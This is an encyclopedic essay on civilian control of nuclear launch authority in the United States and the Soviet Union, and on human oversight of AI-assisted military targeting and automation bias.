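# Civilian control and democratic accountability over nuclear and AI-enabled military command

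## Who may order force, and who can call them to account

Civilian control of the military means that elected or politically appointed civilians, not officers, decide whether and how a state uses armed force. Democratic accountability means that those who use force must explain it to a legislature, a court or voters who can impose consequences. Nuclear weapons make both harder to maintain, because a leader may have minutes to decide on an attack that could kill millions, and an enemy's first strike could kill the leader before they decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) creates a related problem, because software now sorts and proposes targets, and some automated weapons can fire faster than a person can review each shot.

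Command and control usually means the people, procedures and equipment that carry an order to use force from the person who gives it to the crew who execute it, including any checks along the way. For nuclear forces, the sensors, networks and procedures that support the decision and carry the order are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Keeping the decision at the top protects civilian authority, but the system may be slow and a first strike may destroy it. Delegating authority to officers or machines keeps a force able to act, but moves the decision further from elected officials.

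### Control by civilians and control of civilians

A president who alone may order a nuclear strike has complete civilian control over the weapons and need not explain the order to anyone before giving it. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examines why this arrangement still makes people anxious, though it is arguably the most civilian one possible. Part of the reason is that when one person holds all the power, whoever supplies that person's information has enormous influence, and on nuclear matters that is largely the military.

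The American founders worried more about rulers than soldiers. According to Friend's *Mightier Than the Sword*, a study of the civilian role in US defence, they blamed the king for their oppression and saw his army as only his instrument. So they divided military power among civilians, giving Congress the power to raise, fund and regulate the forces and declare war, and the president the power to command them. Friend describes this as civilian control of civilians, and finds that it worked more or less as intended for a century and a half. It weakened after 1945. Long-range aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons removed the time for deliberation assumed in the Constitution. The country also kept a large permanent force, and a series of laws between 1947 and 1958 built up the office of secretary of defense so that civilians could control that force. In the process, Congress gave up much of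 its initiative over military budgets and policy to the executive.

Slocombe (2006), a former US under secretary of defense, argues in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that a decision the executive takes alone can still be democratic, because voters or a parliament choose the executive, every democracy reserves some military decisions for it, and it eventually answers to parliament. The political scientist Robert Dahl was more sceptical. According to *Governing the Bomb*, a comparison of eight nuclear-armed states by Born, Gill and Hänggi (2010), he believed that citizens had not so much delegated authority over nuclear weapons as abandoned it to a small group of specialists, a process he called "alienation of authority".

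Slocombe's own evidence partly supports Dahl, because he could name no country that had acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate about whether to do so. Slocombe's argument also depends heavily on the word "eventually". A legislature can question a minister after a mistaken air strike, but it may not survive a large nuclear exchange, so accountability for nuclear use has to be established mostly beforehand, through rules about who may give the order. For conventional force that relies on AI, holding people to account afterwards still matters a great deal, provided that somebody can reconstruct what the system recommended and what the person approved.

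Civilian control does not require giving one civilian sole authority. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) considers the arguments for sole authority. A crisis may leave no time for a second opinion, and an enemy might hope to paralyse a system that needs two decision-makers by killing one of them. Wellerstein takes both points seriously but observes that a state could require two civilians to agree and allow one to decide alone under conditions fixed in advance.

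### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate order comes and must never go off otherwise. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver's (2017) testimony to the US Senate, treats this always/never dilemma as central to nuclear command and control. Deterrence requires that the weapons always work, because an enemy that believes a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early in any crisis. They must never go off without a legitimate order because of the damage even one detonation would do and the escalation it might start. American warheads therefore have sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes that goes with intended use. Launch orders also go through elaborate authentication procedures, and a coded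 lock called a permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until its crew enters a code that somebody else holds.

It is a dilemma because measures for one aim can harm the other. Feaver's example is predelegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but the risk grows that an officer will fire without authority or in confusion. Born and colleagues sort the tools by the aim they serve. Positive control measures help a legitimate order get through. These are duplicate communication networks, bombers in the air, submarines on patrol and, most importantly, predelegation. Negative control measures prevent the use of weapons without such an order. They include the rule that no one person can launch alone, coded locks, the screening of personnel, a warning organisation separate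 from the command organisation, and storage of warheads by an agency outside the military. Storing warheads this way protects them well against a rogue crew but leaves them of little use in the first minutes of a war.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a study of predelegation in nuclear and cyber conflict, add a third demand that turns the dilemma into a trilemma, which is that political leaders want far stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary arms. This demand differs from "never" because a general who fires under valid advance instructions has used the weapon with authority, even though no civilian made the decision that day. Predelegation leaves legal authority with elected leaders, who can set the conditions as narrowly as they like, but it gives practical control to the commander. Because it is meant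 for when nobody can reach the capital, the commander must already have everything that a valid order needs, and could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain.

Feaver also distinguishes between assertive and delegative control, and Born and colleagues adopt this distinction. Under assertive control, civilians hold the means of use, for instance by keeping the codes or the warheads, which mainly protects against accidents and unauthorised use. Under delegative control, officers hold them, which mainly protects against a strike that kills the leadership. Born and colleagues find faults in both. Delegation presumes a clear line between political and military responsibilities, but the effects of nuclear use go far beyond any battlefield. Assertive control breaks down if a surprise attack destroys the leaders or their means of command. States with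 stable civil-military relations tend to delegate, while states with volatile ones have more reason to want assertive control but may be unable to impose it on their officers.

The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* treats the balance of positive and negative control and the choice between assertive and delegative systems as related decisions. It suggests that some states may vary their arrangements as a crisis or war unfolds. For example, a government that keeps firm control of its weapons in peacetime may hand out the codes within the first days of a war.

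Practice also departs from the rules, so an organisation chart is weak evidence of who could actually fire. Feaver divides a command system into hardware (such as locks), software (the rules on who holds the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and thinks the people matter most. Past American reviews found faults in rules and habits more often than in equipment. Feaver also describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent work-arounds that the seniors may not know about.

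### Nuclear command and NC3

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), former US Air Force general Jack Shanahan explains how American doctrine separates the authority to order nuclear use from the system that serves it. Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out or to stop. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of performing these functions, including facilities, communications, procedures and people. The Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so.

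The authority to order force and the communications that carry the order can fail independently. A president with undisputed authority cannot command forces if communications are down, and working communications will also transmit orders from someone who has usurped that authority.

Bad information is harder to detect than a dead communications line. Shanahan worries that AI in sensors and intelligence tools, including tools that nobody thinks of as nuclear, may give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. The president would still decide, but would rely on information that software had helped produce, perhaps without knowing it. The danger is greatest under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, because leaders may have only minutes to decide. In other crises they may have days or weeks.

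### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of military AI usually focus on a person's role in "the loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the system does not fire if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual decision.

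A supervisor on the loop has to notice an error, understand it and intervene before the system acts, and the time available is getting shorter. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, observes that the rapid merging of data from many sensors speeds up decisions and reopens the question of whether people belong outside, inside or on the loop. Its examples include Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or options. It nominally keeps a human in the loop, because formal approval is left to a person.

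Formal approval may be a very weak safeguard on the use of force. Shanahan expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, particularly in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence ambiguous and the stress extreme. An officer who has twenty seconds for each target and cannot see the underlying evidence is in the loop by definition but may contribute almost no judgment. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe who has the power to stop an attack. To judge how often anyone would use that power, we need evidence about training, workload and time.

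Engineers could have taken people out of the nuclear launch sequence decades ago. Feaver told the senators that every generation of strategic leaders had understood this to be foolhardy, because people bring risks but may also catch a mistake. He favours reforms that give people more time to do so, such as better links between a president and advisers, provided the arsenal remains usable.

### When each check acts

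Some mechanisms of accountability operate years before an order and some years after it.

| Mechanism | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and budgets | Years ahead, when a legislature sets procedures and pays for weapons | Seldom reach a particular order |
| Independent testing | Before a system enters service, and after major changes | Cannot reproduce a real war |
| Prior authorisation | Just before force, when a second person or body must consent | Costs time; an enemy may kill or cut off the second person |
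| Refusal of unlawful orders | Between the order and its execution | Subordinates must recognise illegality, perhaps in minutes |
| Inspectors general (internal watchdogs) | During service and after complaints or failures | Can expose and recommend, but seldom punish |
| Investigations | After an incident | Need records and access to secrets |
| Courts | After harm, or when somebody challenges a law or policy | Slow, and often reluctant in military matters |
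| Elections | At the next vote | Voters must know what happened, and care |

Legislatures have the most power early on, when weapons are still being funded and developed. *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons* (Born, 2007) records that the US Congress refused money for a new nuclear warhead three years running. Congress also has its own research and audit bodies to check what the executive tells it. But legislatures may not use their powers. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, John Garamendi, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee and an arms control advocate, complains that Congress has grown deferential to the military and failed to hold hearings on the status of the Sentinel missile programme, which is severely late and over budget.

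Oversight does not always lead to restraint, because the Congress and public that leaders answer to may not be cautious themselves. Garamendi notes that Congress has repeatedly required the president to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles, and Slocombe recalls that public alarm over supposed "gaps" pushed successive administrations to build more weapons than they might otherwise have thought necessary.

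Testing matters more for AI than it did for older weapons, because nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour from its design. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in 2020. Mishra and colleagues summarise two that bear on control: "reliability" calls for defined uses, with testing and monitoring suited to them, and "governability" calls for a way to deactivate a system. A department has a motive to pass a system it already wants to buy, which is a reason to use testers from outside the programme.

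Once a crisis starts, most of the checks in the table no longer apply. Born and colleagues expect immediate oversight by legislatures and the public to be "marginal if not non-existent". Only refusal and, where the law provides for it, prior authorisation remain. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement, so only refusal is left. Officers train to refuse illegal orders, but Feaver leaves open whether the people down the chain would recognise an authentic nuclear order as a legal one. Wellerstein objects in principle that a system that counts on the military to supply the veto arguably violates civilian control. This objection has little force when an order is plainly unlawful, since an officer who refuses it is upholding law that civilians made, but it is much stronger when an order is terrible but lawful.

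Secrecy hinders nearly everyone who tries to hold decision-makers to account after force has been used. Slocombe calls the courts' role in overseeing the military's compliance with the law "all but non-existent" in the nuclear field. The cases that Born and colleagues think judges could hear concern matters such as radiation illness, the release of documents and the meaning of treaties, rather than any decision to fire.

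### Approvers in series, delegates in parallel

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why adding checks and adding commanders have opposite effects.

Suppose an order must pass several approvers in turn, each of whom independently approves a wrongful order with probability 0.1 and a legitimate one with probability 0.95. With *n* approvers, a wrongful order gets through with probability 0.1ⁿ and a legitimate one with probability 0.95ⁿ. Adding a second approver therefore cuts the share of wrongful orders that get through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the share of legitimate orders that fail from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent. Each approver also adds delay. If each takes two minutes, three approvers use up six minutes of a ten-minute warning.

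This calculation assumes that the approvers err independently, but two approvers who read the same faulty screen may fail together. Automation bias weakens the check even when their errors are independent. If a machine recommends a wrongful strike and each approver accepts its recommendation unread half the time, each passes the strike with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. The probability that both pass it is then about 0.30, thirty times the earlier figure, although the written procedure has not changed.

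Delegation arranges commanders in parallel, so any one of them can order the use of force. If each of 20 commanders independently has a 0.001 chance of acting wrongly over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.02, some twenty times the risk from a single commander. The same structure makes delegation attractive, because only one commander needs to survive a first strike with usable weapons. If each has only a 0.3 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.7²⁰, which is above 0.999. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior American commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. At 0.001 each, the risk of at least one wrongful act would be about 0.007.

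Nobody knows the true probabilities, and for nuclear use there is almost no experience to estimate them from. The structure of a command system is easier to establish, at least once documents and witnesses become available. The same four questions apply to an American bomb store in 1945 and to targeting software in 2026. Who decides, in practice as well as in law? How much time do they have? Who can stop the action, and would that person know enough to do it? Who answers for the result afterwards, to whom, and on what evidence?

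## United States, 1945–1968: authority given to commanders, and locks to take it back

President Harry Truman broadly authorised the use of the atomic bomb but did not personally order the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. The order of 25 July 1945 went to General Carl Spaatz, commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific, with the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. It listed four target cities and instructed Spaatz to drop further bombs as soon as the bomb project's staff had them ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later called the president's role "one of noninterference".

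Truman took control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Early that morning Japan had offered to surrender, and Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Presidential control of nuclear weapons therefore began as a way to stop their use. Its defenders argued only later that one person must decide because there may be no time to ask anyone else.

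### Civilian custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians appointed by the president. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), Congress had first rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission's board and run its staff. But the Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

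The services campaigned for custody of the bombs almost from the start. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking them to the AEC, argued that the services could not be ready to use the bombs unless they held them. Officers added that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never assembled or repaired. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued against military custody, citing the crews' inexperience and saying the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

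The dispute reached Truman on 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) includes the AEC chairman's diary account of the meeting. The defence secretary and the civilian heads of the army and air force pressed Truman to transfer the bombs to the military. The bombs had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off. Truman refused, telling them "this isn't a military weapon", since it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. A week earlier, as Knight-Boyle recounts, he had said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision on use to the president.

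### The weapons move to the military

Truman's refusal lasted less than three years. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the military could hold the casings while the AEC kept the cores. In 1950 the Air Force began moving bomb casings to British bases, and in April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let it take custody of nine complete weapons. The AEC and the military split custody for some years under President Dwight Eisenhower. According to the Department of Defense history, by 1959 the military had full custody of every weapon dispersed to army, navy and air force storage sites.

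Readiness was the main reason. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, planned on taking 40 to 45 days to go to war, which gave civilian custodians time to hand over the bombs. By 1957 it planned on two hours. Newer weapons also had their cores sealed inside, so civilians no longer had a separate part to keep. The stockpile also grew, from 13 bombs in 1947 to thousands of weapons at hundreds of sites.

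Legally, the president was still the only person who could order nuclear use. AEC custody had backed that rule with a physical barrier, but by the end of the 1950s the barrier was largely gone. Officers now held usable weapons, and Eisenhower was secretly giving some of them authority to fire.

### Eisenhower's advance instructions

Eisenhower's advisers feared that a Soviet attack on Washington would kill everyone with authority to order retaliation. The country had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send an order from the president to the forces. In February 1956, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had.

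*Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House analysis from 1958, records that Eisenhower authorised air defence forces in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that also covered attacks from the sea, the defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. This wider authorisation would take effect only once the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and the State Department and the president had approved them, which took until late 1959.

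The commanders who received these instructions included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, still partly censored, contains the instructions for the bomber force. Commanders could "expend" nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. They had to make sure they did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as they could reach the president. Before retaliating for an attack on the United States, they had to confirm through set procedures that a nuclear attack had happened.

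The clearest short account of the conditions is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), written just after President Lyndon Johnson renewed the instructions in what he understood to be basically Eisenhower's form. In it, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described four situations.

| Situation | What commanders could attack | Duty to reach the president |
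|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Military targets in the air | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack | Every effort |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

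Bundy traced the looser rule for air and sea targets to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious if it hit only military forces. That belief is questionable, since an enemy might not treat a nuclear explosion over the Atlantic as less serious. Still, it meant that commanders' widest discretion did not extend to attacks on cities.

The fourth situation was probably the most dangerous. In *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, Burr (2001) points out that, apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun the American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started a nuclear war without hearing from Washington. Eisenhower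 had reservations about this, but Burr thinks he tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, noticed that the 1958 draft counted a single submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged as an attack. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked what would happen if a Middle Eastern country's submarine or aircraft attacked American forces. Commanders could strike every part of an attacking force, including any on Soviet-bloc territory, which with long-range weapons might amount to full retaliation. By 1964, according to Bundy, commanders defending forces overseas could not strike the Soviet Union itself.

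Eisenhower edited the drafts closely. In June 1958 he remarked that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The 1957 authorisation had let authority pass down as far as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, Eisenhower wanted no commander at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive this authority without his specific approval. He also asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

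John F. Kennedy learned of the arrangements the day before his inauguration, when an aide to Eisenhower showed him the book of advance authorisations in the president's emergency satchel. Bundy warned him later that month that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) also reports that in January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. In March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

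### Six or seven readers

Eisenhower expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Lay's memorandum mentions three copies of the amended draft and one sealed copy of the final instructions for each commander. Burr found that even officials writing top secret studies of whether command communications would survive an attack could not freely discuss the advance authorisations. The public first learned of the authorisations in the early 1980s, from the historian David Alan Rosenberg's work, and the first documents came out in 1998.

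The instructions mattered to allied governments because a commander might fire from their territory. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the instructions were bound to leak to these governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. The instructions told commanders to respect agreements with host countries, but in one provision the drafters had replaced a requirement for the host country's consent with a reference to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any". Lay flagged this as a significant change.

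The agreements that existed left Washington a good deal of room to act on its own. Britain had sought a firm right to be consulted since 1950. Knight-Boyle describes the agreement it reached with the United States in 1958, which set up a procedure for joint decisions but made consultation depend on the circumstances at the time. In 1962 the two countries promised to consult the rest of NATO "if time permits". Predelegation was meant for cases in which there would be no time to consult, and allies were in no position to object because they had never seen the instructions.

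Secrecy also prevented Congress from narrowing the officers' authority or asking whether its conditions were sensible, and kept voters from judging the arrangement. During the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about advance authority for commanders, and Johnson denied that any existed. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson did not correct the record, and Americans voted six weeks later with false information from their president about who could start a nuclear war.

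Denying predelegation also had a military drawback. Predelegation discourages a strike on the capital only if the enemy suspects that killing the president will not prevent retaliation. Soviet planners may well have suspected this, but the United States could not openly warn them while its president was denying that commanders had such authority.

### The Joint Committee visits NATO's bases

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created by the 1946 Act with members from both houses, was the one body in Congress with the clearances and expertise to investigate nuclear custody. In early 1960 its opposition stalled a plan to put American warheads, in peacetime, on Genie air-to-air rockets carried by British fighters. The committee asked the administration to propose a change in the law if it wanted joint possession with allies. The administration declined, partly because legislation would limit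 American freedom of action.

In November and December 1960, five members of a congressional subcommittee inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Consultants from the weapons laboratories helped prepare their report, which the subcommittee's chairman, Chet Holifield, sent to President Kennedy in February 1961. In the covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned of the risk of accidental detonation and unauthorised use under what it called a "fictional" custody system. American law required the United States to keep custody and control of its weapons until hostilities began. The members concluded that, under NATO's alert procedures, the United States and the host country in practice shared possession.

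A State Department summary lists their other concerns. They thought a Jupiter missile site in Italy was vulnerable to sabotage, opposed building five more sites in Turkey, and suggested Polaris missiles instead of the Turkish sites. They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, an independent American means of removing or destroying warheads in an emergency, and new arming methods to prevent misuse. They also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee the information on NATO arrangements that the law required.

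The State Department official who wrote the summary remarked skeptically that the members had found what many of them hoped to find. The remark is a fair reason for caution, since the committee had already fought the administration over custody. The committee also wanted to keep allies from restricting nuclear use that Washington might decide on alone, so it did not always seek control for the sake of restraint. But the AEC's acting chairman had joined the trip and reviewed the report, and the new president took the problem seriously. According to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*, Kennedy questioned whether the arrangements conformed to the law, and he and Bundy halted further dispersals to allies until plans for locks were under way.

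The committee's influence depended on secrecy but was also limited by it. The committee did most of this work in closed session, where officials could discuss classified arrangements but voters could not judge the result. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the morning after one such session in February 1960, a New York newspaper ran a well-informed story that pushed the president to discuss custody in public.

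### What a lock could do

The committee's consultants Harold Agnew and John Foster had begun looking into coded locks in 1960. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The order appears with a technical memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner had offered five options, the cheapest covering only Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on quick alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire it. Wiesner estimated that this would cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964.

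These permissive action links (PALs) interrupt the steps that arm a weapon. Whoever holds the code releases it to the crew, either with the order to fire or separately.

The first devices were fairly crude. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, in safes designed to destroy their contents if someone broke in.

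Wiesner listed four purposes for such a lock, in rising order of difficulty. It could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or defeat an organised group or foreign power that had seized the weapon. He was confident that a lock would stop a deranged individual, and thought it would deter troops from unauthorised use. The available equipment could not reliably stop captors who had enough time and skill to bypass it. To stop them, engineers would have to develop weapons that destroyed themselves if tampered with.

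A PAL also does not stop a person who legitimately holds the code, even if the order to use the weapon is unwise or unlawful. Preventing an accidental detonation in a fire or crash takes other safety devices. The control a PAL gives civilians depends on how far down the chain of command the code goes. Wiesner assured Kennedy that in an emergency, headquarters could release the codes to the American custodian with each field unit. Doing so would restore both the readiness and the weak control of 1962. The locks would not stop a commander who had both predelegated authority and the codes.

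The services resisted for much the same reason Brereton had given in 1947. A weapon that needs a code from headquarters is useless if headquarters is destroyed or the radio fails, and any added part may break. Many officers also resented the implication that they could not be trusted. Wiesner thought the equipment was simple enough not to reduce reliability, and argued that any channel that could carry an order to fire could also carry a code. His argument was strong if the president meant to give every order himself, but weaker for forces preparing to fight after the president was dead.

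Kennedy's order applied only to weapons assigned to NATO, and Wiesner's programme had no device for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was especially difficult to fit with a lock because it was so small and likely to be so far forward. Submarine missiles were the longest exception. The Navy argued that submarines were hard to reach by radio and that their isolation already protected the missiles from thieves. Knight-Boyle notes that the Defense Department did not finish fitting a coded control device to these missiles until 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact with the national command could still physically launch, although it had to get around the rules requiring several people to cooperate. British weapons also went without such locks.

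### The Minuteman codes

Minuteman missiles, based in silos in the United States, had coded launch locks too, but people who worked with the missiles disagree about whether the codes were secret. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. By his account, crews following the launch checklist had to check that the panel showed only zeros. Blair also said that McNamara, who had pushed for the locks, was shocked to learn this from him.

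The Air Force denied this in a written answer to Congress a decade later, saying it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account. His evidence is first-hand and specific, but a checklist calling for zeros does not quite prove that they were the unlocking code, since they could have been the panel's resting position. The Air Force also had an obvious interest in denying the story. Code records from the period would settle the matter.

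If Blair was right, civilian leaders believed for more than a decade that they controlled a lock the military had in effect left open. A launch would still have required several officers to act together, so one deranged crew member could not have done it alone. But the code was supposed to stop a group of officers from launching without authority, which it could not do if they all knew it.

### Johnson narrows the instructions

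Johnson inherited Eisenhower's instructions and approved a simplified version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes notes of Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs that month. According to the notes, commanders who could not reach the president were to turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, the power lay with McNamara, the appointed defence secretary. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, so this arrangement bypassed the speaker of the House, an elected politician who was next in the legal line of succession.

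Bundy told Johnson that commanders would retaliate against the Soviet Union, but the orders covered the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc. General Andrew Goodpaster explained in March 1964 that this meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The main war plan already let a living president leave China out of an attack, but commanders acting for a dead president could not exclude it, even if China had done nothing.

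Johnson's advisers asked him to change the instructions on 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record three proposals from Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor. First, commanders would be able to retaliate against the Soviet Union or China separately, and to limit their response if the attack was small or accidental. Second, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, "not nuclear as is now in the plan". Third, they would receive a second document with the instructions, which Burr identifies as a guide to agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs at the meeting agreed to the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

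Burr still does not know what Clifford meant by a limited response, which plan had called for nuclear weapons against a conventional attack, or why the change took until the last months of Johnson's presidency. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union had by then built forces that could survive a first strike, so an indiscriminate attack would almost certainly bring devastating retaliation. The new instructions, which took effect after the commanders received briefings that November, still allowed officers to use nuclear weapons without a president and left the 1956 air defence authority in place. According to Knight-Boyle, the head of North American air defence retained a restricted power to use low-yield weapons until 1992.

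## Soviet Union: warheads in Cuba and the Perimeter system

The Soviet Union began with tighter physical custody of its nuclear weapons than the United States had by the late 1950s. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, for the first decade the weapons industry, not the armed forces, stored the bombs as components, assembled them and delivered them. In 1958 the job passed to a separate branch of the Ministry of Defence, whose troops kept the warheads in their own depots and would bring them out only on an order from the high command. Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons. The early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, so their crews could not have launched a nuclear strike on their own, even though none of these weapons had coded locks.

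This system was based on the assumption that a long crisis would come before any war, giving Moscow time to hand out the weapons and, if necessary, the authority to fire them. It suited weapons near a depot on Soviet soil much better than those the Soviet Union had in Cuba and on submarines in October 1962.

### Ninety-eight tactical warheads

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent Cuba smaller nuclear weapons to defend it against invasion, along with the missiles that caused the Cuban crisis, which could reach American cities. The plan of May 1962 included 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added 12 warheads for the Luna, a short-range battlefield rocket, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft, but rejected a proposal for 18 nuclear-armed Scud missiles. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads in total. The last of these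 warheads left Cuba on 1 December, 59 days after the first nuclear warheads had arrived.

American intelligence found none of the warheads. Its analysts saw Luna launchers in photographs from 25 October and knew the launchers could fire nuclear rockets, but planners discounted the possibility that tactical warheads were on the island. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, was shocked to learn of the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

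### What General Pliyev could order

General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, could not have fired the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow, as far as the National Security Archive can establish. The tactical weapons did not require codes. Kramer (1995) points out in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that only procedure kept Pliyev from using them. His troops stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and he would have needed the cooperation of people all along the chain of command.

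On 8 September 1962 the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff signed the orders to Pliyev. Under *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), only the Soviet government could decide to use Soviet troops in combat. The long-range missiles would fire on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missiles facing the American base at Guantánamo on a signal from the General Staff. The order assigned Luna rockets to three of the infantry regiments but included no separate rule for releasing the rockets' nuclear warheads.

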